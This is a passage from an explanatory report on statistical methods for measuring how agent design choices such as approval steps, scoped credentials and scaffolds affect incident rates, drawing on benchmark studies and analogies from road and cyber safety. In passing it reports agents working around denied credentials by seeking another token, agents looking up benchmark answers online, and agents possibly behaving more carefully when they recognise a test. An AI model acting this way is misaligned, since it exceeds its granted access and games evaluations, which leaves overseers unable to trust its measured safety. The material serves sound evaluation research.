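- without a reviewer: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 1.09%, or 109 incidents per 10,000 runs
- with a reviewer: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%, or about 30 per 10,000 runs
- ratio: 0.27

If the analyst adjusts for whether an error spread, the ratio becomes 1.0, because the reviewer makes no difference among runs where errors spread or among runs where they didn't. The company might then remove a reviewer that was preventing nearly three quarters of its incidents. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the regression output, since both confounders and mediators are correlated with the design and with incidents. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know that task risk influenced the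 choice of design and that the design influenced whether errors spread. The measures of coordination in Kim and colleagues' agent-scaling regression also result from the design.

The amount of computation an agent uses can be a mediator too. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can load when they seem useful. Zhang argues that if the question is whether to deploy a component as it is, the extra computation it uses is part of its effect and not a confounder. Comparing agents that use the same amount of computation answers a different question. Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the benefits of extra components often vanished when a plain web agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. That result matters to a company deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it doesn't mean that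 the components had no effect.

### Selecting on a common effect

An analyst can also create a false association by choosing which runs to study. Suppose approval has no effect on incidents and no connection with task risk. The company makes 5,000 runs of each of the four kinds in the approval table, with 50 incidents in each high-risk group and 5 in each low-risk group. To save storage, it keeps the logs of all runs with approval and all high-risk runs, and deletes the rest. The remaining logs give:

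- with approval: 55 incidents in 10,000 runs, or 55 per 10,000
- without approval: 50 incidents in 5,000 runs, or 100 per 10,000
- rate ratio: 0.55

Approval now appears to prevent almost half of all incidents, although it has no effect. The company keeps a log if a run had approval or was high-risk, so any surviving log without approval must come from a high-risk run. The company could still get the right answer by comparing only high-risk runs, if it had recorded each run's risk. This wouldn't work if engineers had instead kept whatever logs looked worrying to them.

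Selecting runs by something that happened after they started causes a similar bias. Zhang gives an extreme example in which a skill is useless, every run has a 50% chance of success, and the agent happens to load the skill only in runs that succeed. A researcher compares the runs in which the agent loaded the skill with independent runs of the same tasks without it. The success rates are 100% and 50%, so the useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Comparing runs of the same tasks does not remove the bias, because the group with the skill includes only successful runs.

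Zhang also discusses real results, by Cho and Park, in which the apparent effect of retrieving a skill changes sign with the comparison. Agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't, but the two groups of tasks differed substantially in difficulty. On the tasks where they retrieved a skill, agents did worse than in paired runs with skills disabled. Zhang doesn't treat this negative result as a causal effect either, because Cho and Park still selected tasks by what the agent did. A company testing an optional checking agent can avoid this problem by comparing all runs where the checker was available, whether or not the agent used it, with all runs where it wasn't.

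### Why one table rarely gives several causal effects

The company's regression gave 0.5 for approval and 10 for task risk. It estimated that approval halves the incident rate for work of the same risk, and that high-risk work has ten times the incident rate of low-risk work with the same approval status. In the approval table, high-risk work had 110 incidents in 20,000 runs and low-risk work had 19 in 20,000, a ratio of only 5.8. This ratio is lower than ten because high-risk work usually had approval.

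Approval is a mediator between task risk and incidents. The coefficient of 10 compares high-risk and low-risk work under the same approval setting, so it leaves out the protection that high-risk work gets from being more likely to have approval. The coefficient may also be confounded by factors that the analyst had no reason to include because they don't affect the choice of approval. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading such a coefficient as the total effect of task risk, because medical papers usually print their coefficients in Table 2.

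An analyst who wants the effects of approval, permissions and memory will therefore probably need three regressions, each with adjustments chosen for one feature. Jiang and Colditz built each of their analyses around one behaviour. Besides their study of curiosity, they followed 106 agents through 20 data-analysis tasks each to see whether agents that inspected the data more often on earlier tasks made fewer mistakes on the next. After adjustment for the model and the task, each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong or missing answer (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98). They do not rank the models, although the regression includes a term for each.

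### Warning lights at railway crossings

Ezra Hauer's case study, *Cause, effect and regression in road safety* (2010), examines whether regression can measure the effect of a safety device. The device was flashing lights, which replaced crossbucks, the plain X-shaped warning signs, at railway crossings. Some researchers had estimated the benefit by using regression to compare crossings with lights to crossings without them, while others had compared the same crossings before and after the change.

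Hauer describes the regression results as "all over the place". Confounding by indication is an obvious possible cause, since a busy crossing with poor visibility is more likely to get lights and more likely to have crashes. But he doesn't claim that it must be the cause, because lights may really help much more at some crossings than at others. He argues that the regressions can't confirm or refute each other because they adjusted for different variables. Hauer and Persaud had already concluded in *Rail-highway grade crossings* that the estimates then in use for warning devices were wrong.

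Confounding is still a problem. In a regression from *Investigating the effectiveness of safety countermeasures at highway-rail at-grade crossings* (Keramati et al., 2021), adding stop signs to crossings that had only crossbucks appears to increase crashes. The signs might confuse drivers, but authorities might also have put them at crossings that were already dangerous.

The before-and-after studies in Hauer's case agreed closely, but they gave average effects that did not apply to specific conditions, so they were little help to an engineer deciding about one quiet country crossing. Hauer accepts that regressions would be more useful for such decisions if they captured cause and effect, but sees little reason to believe they do.

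Before-and-after studies have their own weakness, regression to the mean. As SSTI's *A troubled marriage between safety research and practice* (2019) explains, a location that is extremely dangerous one year will probably be safer the next, even if no one intervenes. Suppose each of a company's teams has a long-run average of two incidents a year, with only chance variation, and the company imposes approval on every team that had five or more last year. Even if approval has no effect, those teams' average will fall by about 63%, from about 5.4 incidents in the bad year to 2 in the next.

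Zayandehroodi, Mojaradi and colleagues (2025) note that some before-and-after methods correct for this, but that comparing different sites is often the only practical option. Agents are harder to study than crossings because approval steps are much less standardized than flashing lights. If regressions produced inconsistent results for the lights, a single regression on approval steps deserves little confidence.

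### Security controls and breaches

Cyber security researchers have compared companies that have particular controls with companies that don't, to try to learn which controls prevent breaches. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed this research and showed how simple correlations can make more security spending, or even applying software updates, look harmful. One likely reason is that companies with more to steal attract more attackers and also spend more on defence. After accounting for threats and exposure, Woods and Böhme found that security does help explain which companies get compromised. But they concluded that the answer to which interventions effectively reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence".

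According to *The Drivers of Cyber Risk*, banks and other financial companies face more attacks than other sectors but have lower average costs, because they spend proportionately more on security. An analyst who counted attacks might conclude that this spending was counterproductive, but would conclude the opposite from the costs.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. Exposing fewer systems to attackers and installing security updates quickly were consistently among the strongest predictors of fewer incidents. But an organization's size can easily hide the effect of its security. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

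The review also found puzzling results for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login. A Microsoft study found that MFA reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared companies in 2023, it found that among 11 controls, MFA had the weakest association with fewer claims. Its ratio was 1.44, compared with 5.58 for hardening, which means configuring systems to be harder to attack. This may be because companies apply MFA inconsistently, or because the large companies Marsh serves face more capable attackers. Marsh also didn't adjust for the other controls when it tested each one, so its ranking could partly reflect which controls well-run companies tend to have.

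More recent insurance data have the same limitation. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. Companies whose MFA could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker MFA. But companies that hold rehearsals probably take other precautions too. According to Computer Weekly, the 2025 results are also not directly comparable with those from 2023. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) discusses why larger European customers make fewer claims than American ones, and mentions both how likely customers are to be attacked and their security controls. Claim frequencies alone can't separate the two.

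The publishers also have commercial interests. Marsh sells insurance and risk advice, Chubb sells insurance, and Microsoft was evaluating its own product. For its 2023 study, Marsh McLennan matched claims with self-assessment questionnaires, and companies that want insurance have a reason to describe their security favourably. According to the 2024 review, it is reassuring that the best-supported measures are routine work that is hard to sell. That makes commercial bias less likely but does not reduce confounding, because a well-run company will install updates quickly and also avoid incidents in other ways.

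A stronger argument in the review is that correlations are more credible when the mechanism is well understood. We know how a software update closes a hole that attackers use. We also know how a reviewer can refuse a destructive command, so we can reasonably believe that approval prevents some incidents. But knowing the mechanism doesn't tell us whether approval prevents 10% or 50% of them.

### Better records

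Defenders of regression reply that confounding is a problem of missing information, and that agents leave much better records than railway crossings or companies. A scaffold can save the request, the model version, the available credentials and everything the agent did before it reached an approval step, whereas a doctor's reasons for choosing a drug are often not in the patient's file. If software uses a fixed rule to decide which runs require approval, the analyst may even know exactly why each run required it.

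This is an advantage, but Zhang lists further conditions for estimating the effect of an agent's choices from logs, and two apply here. Among runs with the same logged details, those with and without approval must be alike in everything else that affects incidents (exchangeability). Every situation of interest must also include both runs with approval and runs without it (positivity). A fixed rule makes exchangeability more plausible but can violate positivity. For example, if the software requires approval for every change to live data, there are no unapproved changes to compare.

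Jiang and Colditz had complete logs and gave every agent the same tasks, yet they still say they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding. Public catalogues such as *The Agent Incident Registry* are much further from these conditions.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the design feature cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. Suppose some teams require approval when an agent changes data, but not when it only answers questions from the data. Approval should then make no difference to how often the answers are wrong. If teams with approval still have 30% fewer wrong answers, something else about those teams, such as more careful users, is probably responsible. If that other factor also reduces harmful changes by 30%, the ratio of 0.5 for approval should be corrected to 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.

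In the 2024 security review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. This comparison is in effect a negative control, because MFA has no obvious effect on a company's ability to recover its data. The difference suggests that companies with MFA are better run in other ways, which could make MFA look better at preventing attacks than it is.

A related check is to look for an effect before the supposed cause. Marsh's *MythBusters* uses over a decade of data to test whether buying cyber insurance makes a company more likely to suffer a ransomware attack. Marsh and researchers at the University of St. Gallen adjusted for year, revenue, number of employees, industry and location. Marsh found no detectable difference in attacks between future buyers and other companies before any purchase, and no evidence that attacks increased afterwards.

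This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it doesn't justify Marsh's stronger conclusion that buying insurance "does not increase ransomware risk". Marsh had grouped companies with similar earlier trends, so the similarity before purchase was partly a result of the method. Insurers also commonly require security controls, and if companies improved their security to qualify, this could have hidden an increase in attacks. Marsh also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the insurance. A negative control can reveal confounding but can't prove its absence, since it may not share all the confounders of the outcome of interest.

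### E-values

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. The E-value is a simple version. For a risk ratio R above 1,

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

and for a ratio below 1, the analyst first replaces it with 1/R. The company's adjusted ratio for approval was 0.5, so R = 2 and E = 2 + √2 = 3.4. Suppose the worry is that careless teams avoid approval. To explain the whole result, carelessness could be 3.4 times as common among the runs without approval and also multiply the incident rate by 3.4, after adjustment for task risk. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

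The upper end of the 95% interval was 0.80, which gives R = 1.25 and E = 1.8, so a much weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant. For Jiang and Colditz's finding on curiosity and probing, the E-value is 3.3 for the odds ratio of 1.96 but only 1.4 for the lower end of its interval, 1.08. An agent's early misunderstanding of its instructions could plausibly have an effect of that size on both behaviours. These E-values treat the odds ratio as a risk ratio, which is reasonable if probing is rare at any one command.

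A result with a large E-value can still be wrong. The misleading ratio of 2.4 in the approval table has an E-value of 4.2, but high-risk tasks were nine times as common among the runs with approval and multiplied the incident rate by ten, so task risk was easily strong enough to reverse the result. An analyst without data on task risk could have calculated the E-value but would have needed to know the company's work to realize that such a strong confounder was likely. The E-value also covers only confounding, so errors in counting incidents or selecting runs could still produce the whole result. A randomized test deals with confounding more directly because chance decides which runs get approval.

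## Controlled tests, staged changes and replayed logs

In the simplest randomized test, the company's scaffold draws a random number at the start of each live run and requires approval in half of the runs. Risky tasks, careful users and new model versions will then be about equally common in both halves, and so will any unrecorded confounders.

A randomized test of approval still relies on some assumptions. One run must not affect another, but if an agent without approval corrupts a shared table, agents with approval may fail when they read it. The test must also resemble the eventual policy, but reviewers who see half of the requests may read them more carefully than reviewers who see all of them. Few companies would randomize whether a person checks the deletion of customer data, so the test may leave out the runs where approval matters most.

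*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized experiment in which five people tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers. Who had help from a coding agent on which paper was decided at random. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long as working with it. Every paper was attempted at least once with the agent and at least once without it, so the hard papers could not all end up in one group. However, the five people co-authored the study and knew when they had help. Time is also much easier to study than incidents, because every attempt takes some time and very few attempts cause harm.

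### Every model with every scaffold

Researchers can give every design the same tasks in tests outside live use. In a crossed test, they run every model with every scaffold on those tasks. This prevents differences in task difficulty, or a habit of pairing the best model with the newest scaffold, from biasing the comparison between designs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, crossed seven models from 2025 with three scaffolds on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The 21 pairs had pass rates of 19% to 45%:

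| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29% | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 34% | 38% | 34% |

The averages vary about as much between scaffolds as between models. A company that tested only with MiniSWE would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro last, although with Terminus2 that model did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

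This looks like an interaction between model and scaffold, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of about 85 tasks, so its 95% interval extends roughly 10 points either side. If the runs were independent, chance could easily produce an apparent interaction this large even if the effects of model and scaffold simply added up. Comparing the pairs task by task would be a more sensitive test.

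In addition, 1,197 of the test's 5,040 possible runs ended abnormally, and Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks on which nearly every pair had a complete run. They attribute most of these failures to infrastructure. But if one scaffold hangs more often than another, leaving out the runs that hung makes it look better. Starace's results changed a great deal depending on how crashed runs were treated. Also, 71.4% of the runs came from earlier public data. The researchers matched the model versions and test settings, but a difference between old and new runs could still look like a difference between agents.

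Nadgir and colleagues found a much clearer interaction on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. GPT-5.4 failed 19 of 39 tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold but only 2 with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Of the 19 failed tasks, 18 succeeded in at least one configuration of Codex CLI. That count is slightly inflated because each task had several chances to succeed, but 17 succeeded with the same reasoning effort. With Claude Opus 4.6, however, CORE-Agent did best, solving every task, while Claude Code solved 92% and OpenCode 82%.

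The scaffolds differed in their time limits as well as their software, with five hours per task for CORE-Agent and 45 minutes for the others. CORE-Agent did poorly with GPT-5.4 despite having longer, but the extra time may have made it look better with Opus 4.6. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer and then ran out of time. Measuring the effect of the time limit would require a test that changes only the limit.

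A test by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to changing only one thing. They used a second model as a monitor, which read the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already gone wrong beyond recovery. The monitor caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. The requirements are the obvious explanation for the increase, but even with them the monitor missed most failures and rarely gave any advance warning.

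A crossed test doesn't prevent bias in comparisons between strategies that the agents chose themselves. Nadgir and colleagues report that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired a paper's code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it. The gap was about the same among the tasks where both strategies occurred, which rules out some differences in difficulty as the cause. But the agents may have chosen to rewrite when the repair was already going badly.

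### Bugs and version changes

The measured effect of a scaffold includes the effects of its bugs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. One scaffold, for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, gave the model worked examples to imitate, and some of these came from the benchmark itself. The team discovered this only after finishing the runs, when they searched the logs with a language model, and then excluded the scaffold. Randomization would not have removed the error, because the leaked examples were part of the scaffold being tested.

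Version changes can be just as misleading. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench with an older version of Codex CLI than with a newer one, which ended its attempts much sooner. An analyst who recorded only "Codex CLI" would have missed this. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers also replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. A company that tests its old design in March and its new one in June may therefore be comparing two models. Alternating between the designs on the same days avoids most of this problem.

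### Repeating each task

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail it on the next attempt. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds on all five attempts for 80% of tasks, but the second does so for about 33% (0.8⁵). *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the average success rate and the share of tasks on which every run succeeds, since the average is the same for both agents.

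The company can predict which tasks the first agent will fail and stop giving it those tasks. Because the second agent could fail on any task, checking every run is more useful than restricting its tasks.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored the consistency of each task as

(2p − 1)²

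where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, a task with four successes scores 0.36, and a task with three scores 0.04. With only five runs, even a coin flip would score 0.2 on average. Consistency was low for every model. An overall reliability score, which also covers things like sensitivity to rewording, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen much more. Each benchmark had only one scaffold, so the study can't show whether a different scaffold would make the same models more consistent.

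Repeated runs also help to interpret crossed tests. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy with two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks. They take this as evidence that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. However, some of the 12 could be tasks on which Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time with either scaffold, and one run with each scaffold can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends variance component analysis, which divides the variation in results into parts due to the agent, the task and the combination of the two. Repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of the combination from chance.

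*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating tests more times where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, which makes it harder to relax them if a preferred design narrowly fails.

### Staged rollouts

Companies usually introduce a change to a few teams first. Suppose the pilot teams' incidents fall from 4 to 2 per 1,000 runs after they get a new approval step. This seems to halve the rate, but the rate in the other teams falls from 4 to 3 over the same period, perhaps because everyone received a better model. Difference-in-differences uses the other teams to estimate what would have happened anyway:

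- pilot teams: 2 / 4 = 0.5
- other teams: 3 / 4 = 0.75
- rate ratio credited to the change: 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67

The change therefore gets credit for a reduction of a third, not a half. In a Poisson regression, the same calculation is

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × pilot + b₂ × after + b₃ × pilot × after + log(runs)

Here exp(b₁) = 1 is the ratio of the two groups' incident rates before the change, exp(b₂) = 0.75 is the general trend, and exp(b₃) = 0.67 is the effect of the change. The groups don't need to start at the same rate, because b₁ accounts for any lasting difference between them. This is a big advantage over comparing teams at a single time, since a team's care for safety is hard to measure but may change little from one quarter to the next.

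The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the change, the pilot teams' rate would have moved in the same way as the other teams' rate. The company can't observe this directly, but it can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier quarters. The assumption would fail if the pilot teams also received extra training, or if their tasks became easier that quarter. If the approval step also leads people to report incidents they used to miss, the recorded rate will fall by less than the true rate.

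The regression assumes that both groups would have changed "in the same way" in the sense of changing by the same proportion. If the pilot teams had started at 8 incidents per 1,000, a proportional trend would predict a fall to 6, but subtracting the same one incident per 1,000 would predict 7. The two calculations agree in the first example only because both groups started at 4.

Removing the general trend makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 runs in each group and period, the simple before-and-after ratio of 0.5 has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.86. The corrected ratio of 0.67 is a better estimate, but it depends on four counts instead of two. Its interval is 0.33 to 1.4, which includes 1, so the evidence of an effect is weaker.

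Choosing the pilot teams by lottery makes the parallel trends assumption much more believable. Companies more often choose volunteers or the teams that have just had the most trouble, and choosing the most troubled teams introduces regression to the mean.

### A fix after a bad quarter

Suppose one agent system has 8 incidents in a quarter, while similar systems average 3. The company adds a second agent to check the system's work, and incidents fall to 4 the next quarter. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean.

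Empirical Bayes estimates how much. It combines the system's own count with the average for similar systems:

expected count = w × average of similar systems + (1 − w) × own count

With a weight w of 0.4, the company should have expected 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6 incidents in the next quarter without the fix. It should therefore credit the fix with a fall from 6 to 4, which is a third rather than a half.

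The weight comes from the spread of counts among the similar systems. If they all had the same underlying rate, the variance would be 3, as in a Poisson model. Suppose the actual variance is 7.5. Chance then explains 3 of the 7.5, and the other 4.5 reflects real differences between systems. The weight is the share due to chance:

w = 3 / 7.5 = 0.4

If the variance were only 3, w would be 1. The 8 incidents would be due to bad luck alone, and the company should have expected 3 the next time. If the systems differed very widely, w would be close to 0 and the system's own record would be the best predictor. These figures correspond to the negative binomial model with α = 0.5, in which w = 1 / (1 + α × average). The method is called "empirical" because the analyst estimates the spread from data instead of assuming it.

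A longer record needs less correction. If the system had averaged 8 incidents a quarter over four quarters, its total would be 32, compared with a yearly average of 12. If the differences between systems last all year, the weight on the average falls to 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 12) = 0.14, and the expected count is 7.3 a quarter.

The result also depends on which systems count as similar. If the company's system writes to live databases, and agents that do so average 6 incidents, then with the same α the weight is 0.25 and the expected count is 7.5, so the fall to 4 is a reduction of nearly half. The company should choose the comparison group before it looks at the result.

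Even the corrected fall of a third may be due to chance. If the fix did nothing, a system with this record would still have 4 or fewer incidents in the next quarter about 35% of the time, under the original assumptions. Empirical Bayes also doesn't correct for a general trend, so the company should compare the system with others that didn't get the fix.

### Replaying old logs

A company can sometimes estimate the effect of a change before making it by checking what the change would have done to past runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out when this is valid in *AGENT-RISK*. The logged outcomes still hold for runs that the change would have left untouched, provided that nothing else changes and the agent doesn't behave differently in anticipation of the change.

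The 40,000 runs with broad credentials had 12 incidents. Suppose that in 39,000 of these runs, the agent used only access that narrow credentials would also have given it, and that 5 of the incidents happened in those 39,000 runs. Narrowing the credentials would not have prevented those 5. In the other 1,000 runs, narrow credentials would have denied the agent something it used, and the company can't tell from the log what the agent would have done next. It might have stopped, asked a person, or looked for another token, as the PocketOS agent did. Narrowing the credentials could therefore have prevented at most 7 of the 12 incidents, but the company doesn't know how many it would have prevented, or whether the agent's workarounds would have caused new ones.

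This calculation needs a record of which data the agent used in each run. If the scaffold didn't save it, the company can't separate the 39,000 runs from the 1,000, and more runs without that record would not help. A company that expects to reconsider its permissions next year should start recording now how its agents use them.

Replay is least useful for a new model, because the model affects every step. In a test for *AGENT-RISK*, the original model reproduced all 99 logged runs when given the recorded inputs again, but a new model reproduced none. Estimating the new model's incident rate without further assumptions therefore required fresh runs rather than the old log.

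### Tests and deployment

A controlled test can compare two designs accurately, but its result can still be wrong for a company whose tasks differ from those in the test. Suppose a confirmation step reduces wrong deletions from 8% to 2% on tasks where two databases have similar names, and makes no difference on other tasks, where the rate is 1%. If half of the test tasks involve similar names, the overall rate falls from 4.5% to 1.5%, a ratio of 0.33. If only 5% of the company's tasks involve similar names, its overall rate falls from 1.35% to 1.05%, a ratio of 0.78.

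The company can fix this particular problem by weighting the test results to match its own mix of tasks, but only for kinds of task that the test includes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually have fixed environments, whereas in deployment people migrate databases and update tools. They recommend changing such things during tests. Nadgir and colleagues tried 19 tasks from mostly different scientific fields and found that the best agents still scored near the maximum. This is encouraging, but all of those agents used Codex CLI, so the result doesn't show that a difference between scaffolds would carry over.

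Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks at the hardest level of CORE-Bench, and shortcuts to the answer in 20. Four tasks had both. Random scoring errors make it harder to detect a difference between designs. Shortcuts can create a false difference, because a scaffold with better web search may find more of them.

Test scores also may not reflect the harm a failure would cause in real use. Kapoor and colleagues note that a web benchmark gives the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. When they analyzed agent logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which would be an incident in real use. A test meant to help estimate incident rates should count such actions directly. Rabanser and colleagues did this for a customer-service benchmark, using a language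 model to look for violations such as unauthorized changes, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common. None of the crossed tests described here included a person approving the agent's actions, so they provide no direct evidence about approval steps. Adding a reviewer to a test would help, but someone who knows that the database is fake may not read requests the way a busy engineer would.

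Worse, the agent may recognize that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents search for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and in eight cases agents found the official answer. An agent that recognizes a test might also be more careful than usual. If this halves its destructive commands under every design, the rate ratio stays the same. But if the agent issues no destructive commands during the test, an approval step has nothing to stop and will look useless, even if it would prevent many incidents in deployment.

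This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but tests are still useful. Many of the failures in these studies look like ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an error message, and an agent that knows it is being tested has no obvious reason to make more of them. A company can also check for this problem by giving the agent copies of real past tasks and comparing how often it issues destructive commands in the test and in live use. If the rate is 2 per 1,000 runs in the test and 20 per 1,000 in live use on the same kinds of task, the company should not trust the test's estimate of what approval prevents and should run a staged rollout instead.

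## Small samples, rare events and failures that are not independent

Suppose the company's new agent makes 3,000 test runs and never deletes anything it should have kept. Its observed incident rate is zero, but an agent with a true rate of 1 incident per 1,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. The company therefore can't be confident that the true rate is much lower than 1 in 1,000.

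### No incidents so far

If each run has a probability p of an incident, the chance of no incidents in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The rule works for n above about 30.

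The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company's monitors catch only half of all incidents, the limit doubles to 6 / n, or 2 per 1,000 runs.

The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is that drug companies should use the rule of three for some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and should not calculate frequencies from voluntary reports. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. For a trial of 300 patients, for instance, it gives a limit of 1%, however rare the side effect is.

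*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a problem that arises in comparisons. Suppose design A had no incidents in 3,000 runs and design B had one in the same number. If an analyst uses the rule of three for A and the observed rate for B, the estimates are 1 incident per 1,000 runs for A and 0.33 for B, so B looks safer even though it had the incident. The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the corresponding limit for B is 1.6 per 1,000.

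The other problem is adding limits together. If the company lists ten kinds of incident and saw none of them in 3,000 runs, the ten limits of 1 per 1,000 add up to 10 per 1,000. But it saw no incident of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 1 per 1,000.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Now suppose the company wants to know whether approval halves an incident rate of 1 per 1,000 runs. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With incident rates r₁ and r₂, the number of runs it needs in each group is about

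n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% significance level. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, n is about 47,000. The company would expect 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other, or 71 in all.

Multiplying n by the sum of the two rates gives the total number of incidents needed, which depends only on the ratio between the rates. Detecting a halving from a rate of 1 per million would also take 71 incidents, but the company would need a thousand times as many runs to observe that many.

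| Reduction | Incidents needed in total | Runs per group, starting from 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 71 | 47,000 |
| A third | 196 | 118,000 |
| A fifth | 636 | 353,000 |

In the company's records from last year, approval seemed to reduce incidents by a third, from 3 to 2 per 10,000 runs. Confirming a reduction of that size would take about 390,000 runs in each group. At 60,000 runs a year in total, collecting them would take 13 years.

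If approval really prevents a third of incidents, the company had only about a 6% chance of getting a significant result from last year's 16 incidents, because significance required that at most one of them occur in the runs with approval. Such a result would also have been misleading. A split of 15 to 1 gives a rate ratio of 0.13, so the company would have concluded that approval prevents 87% of incidents. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects in this way, so a large effect estimated from a few incidents deserves suspicion. Near misses can add events to the analysis if they have the same causes as the incidents.

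### Runs that fail together

The calculation so far treats every run as independent. Suppose instead that each customer makes 50 runs with one design, and that the outcomes of two runs for the same customer have a correlation of 0.05. The company then has to multiply its sample size by the design effect:

1 + (runs per cluster − 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

It now needs about 162,000 runs in each group instead of 47,000.

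A correlation of 0.05 between runs for the same customer has a large effect when incidents are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 has an incident and each customer has 50 runs. If one of a customer's runs has an incident, each of the other 49 has a 5.1% chance of one, about 50 times the average, and together they will have about 2.5 incidents on average. Incidents may cluster this way because, for example, one customer has two databases with confusing names. With this clustering, 244 incidents provide only about as much information as 71 independent ones.

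Clustering also weakens the evidence from runs without incidents. If the 3,000 runs without an incident came in clusters like these, they provide about as much information as 870 independent runs, and the upper limit on the incident rate rises from 1 to 3.4 per 1,000 runs. Recruiting more customers helps much more than getting more runs from each. With 10 runs per customer and the same correlation, the comparison would need only about 68,000 runs in each group.

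Repeated tests of one task can be even more strongly correlated. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, usually with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Ten attempts that always have the same result give no more information than one, so the 11,650 results contain much less information than their number suggests.

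Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommend a beta-binomial model for such data. An ordinary binomial model gives the same chance of success to all attempts with the same predictors. The beta-binomial model lets that chance vary around the predicted value, much as the negative binomial model does for counts. It fitted the GAIA results better than the ordinary binomial model did.

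They also take the comparison of models as evidence that reasoning effort affects success. This is less convincing because the model with reasoning effort was beta-binomial and the model without it was binomial, so either difference could explain the better fit. Their estimates of the effect are better evidence, and were positive for o3-mini at every level of difficulty and for o1 except on hard tasks.

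### Nineteen actions in ten runs

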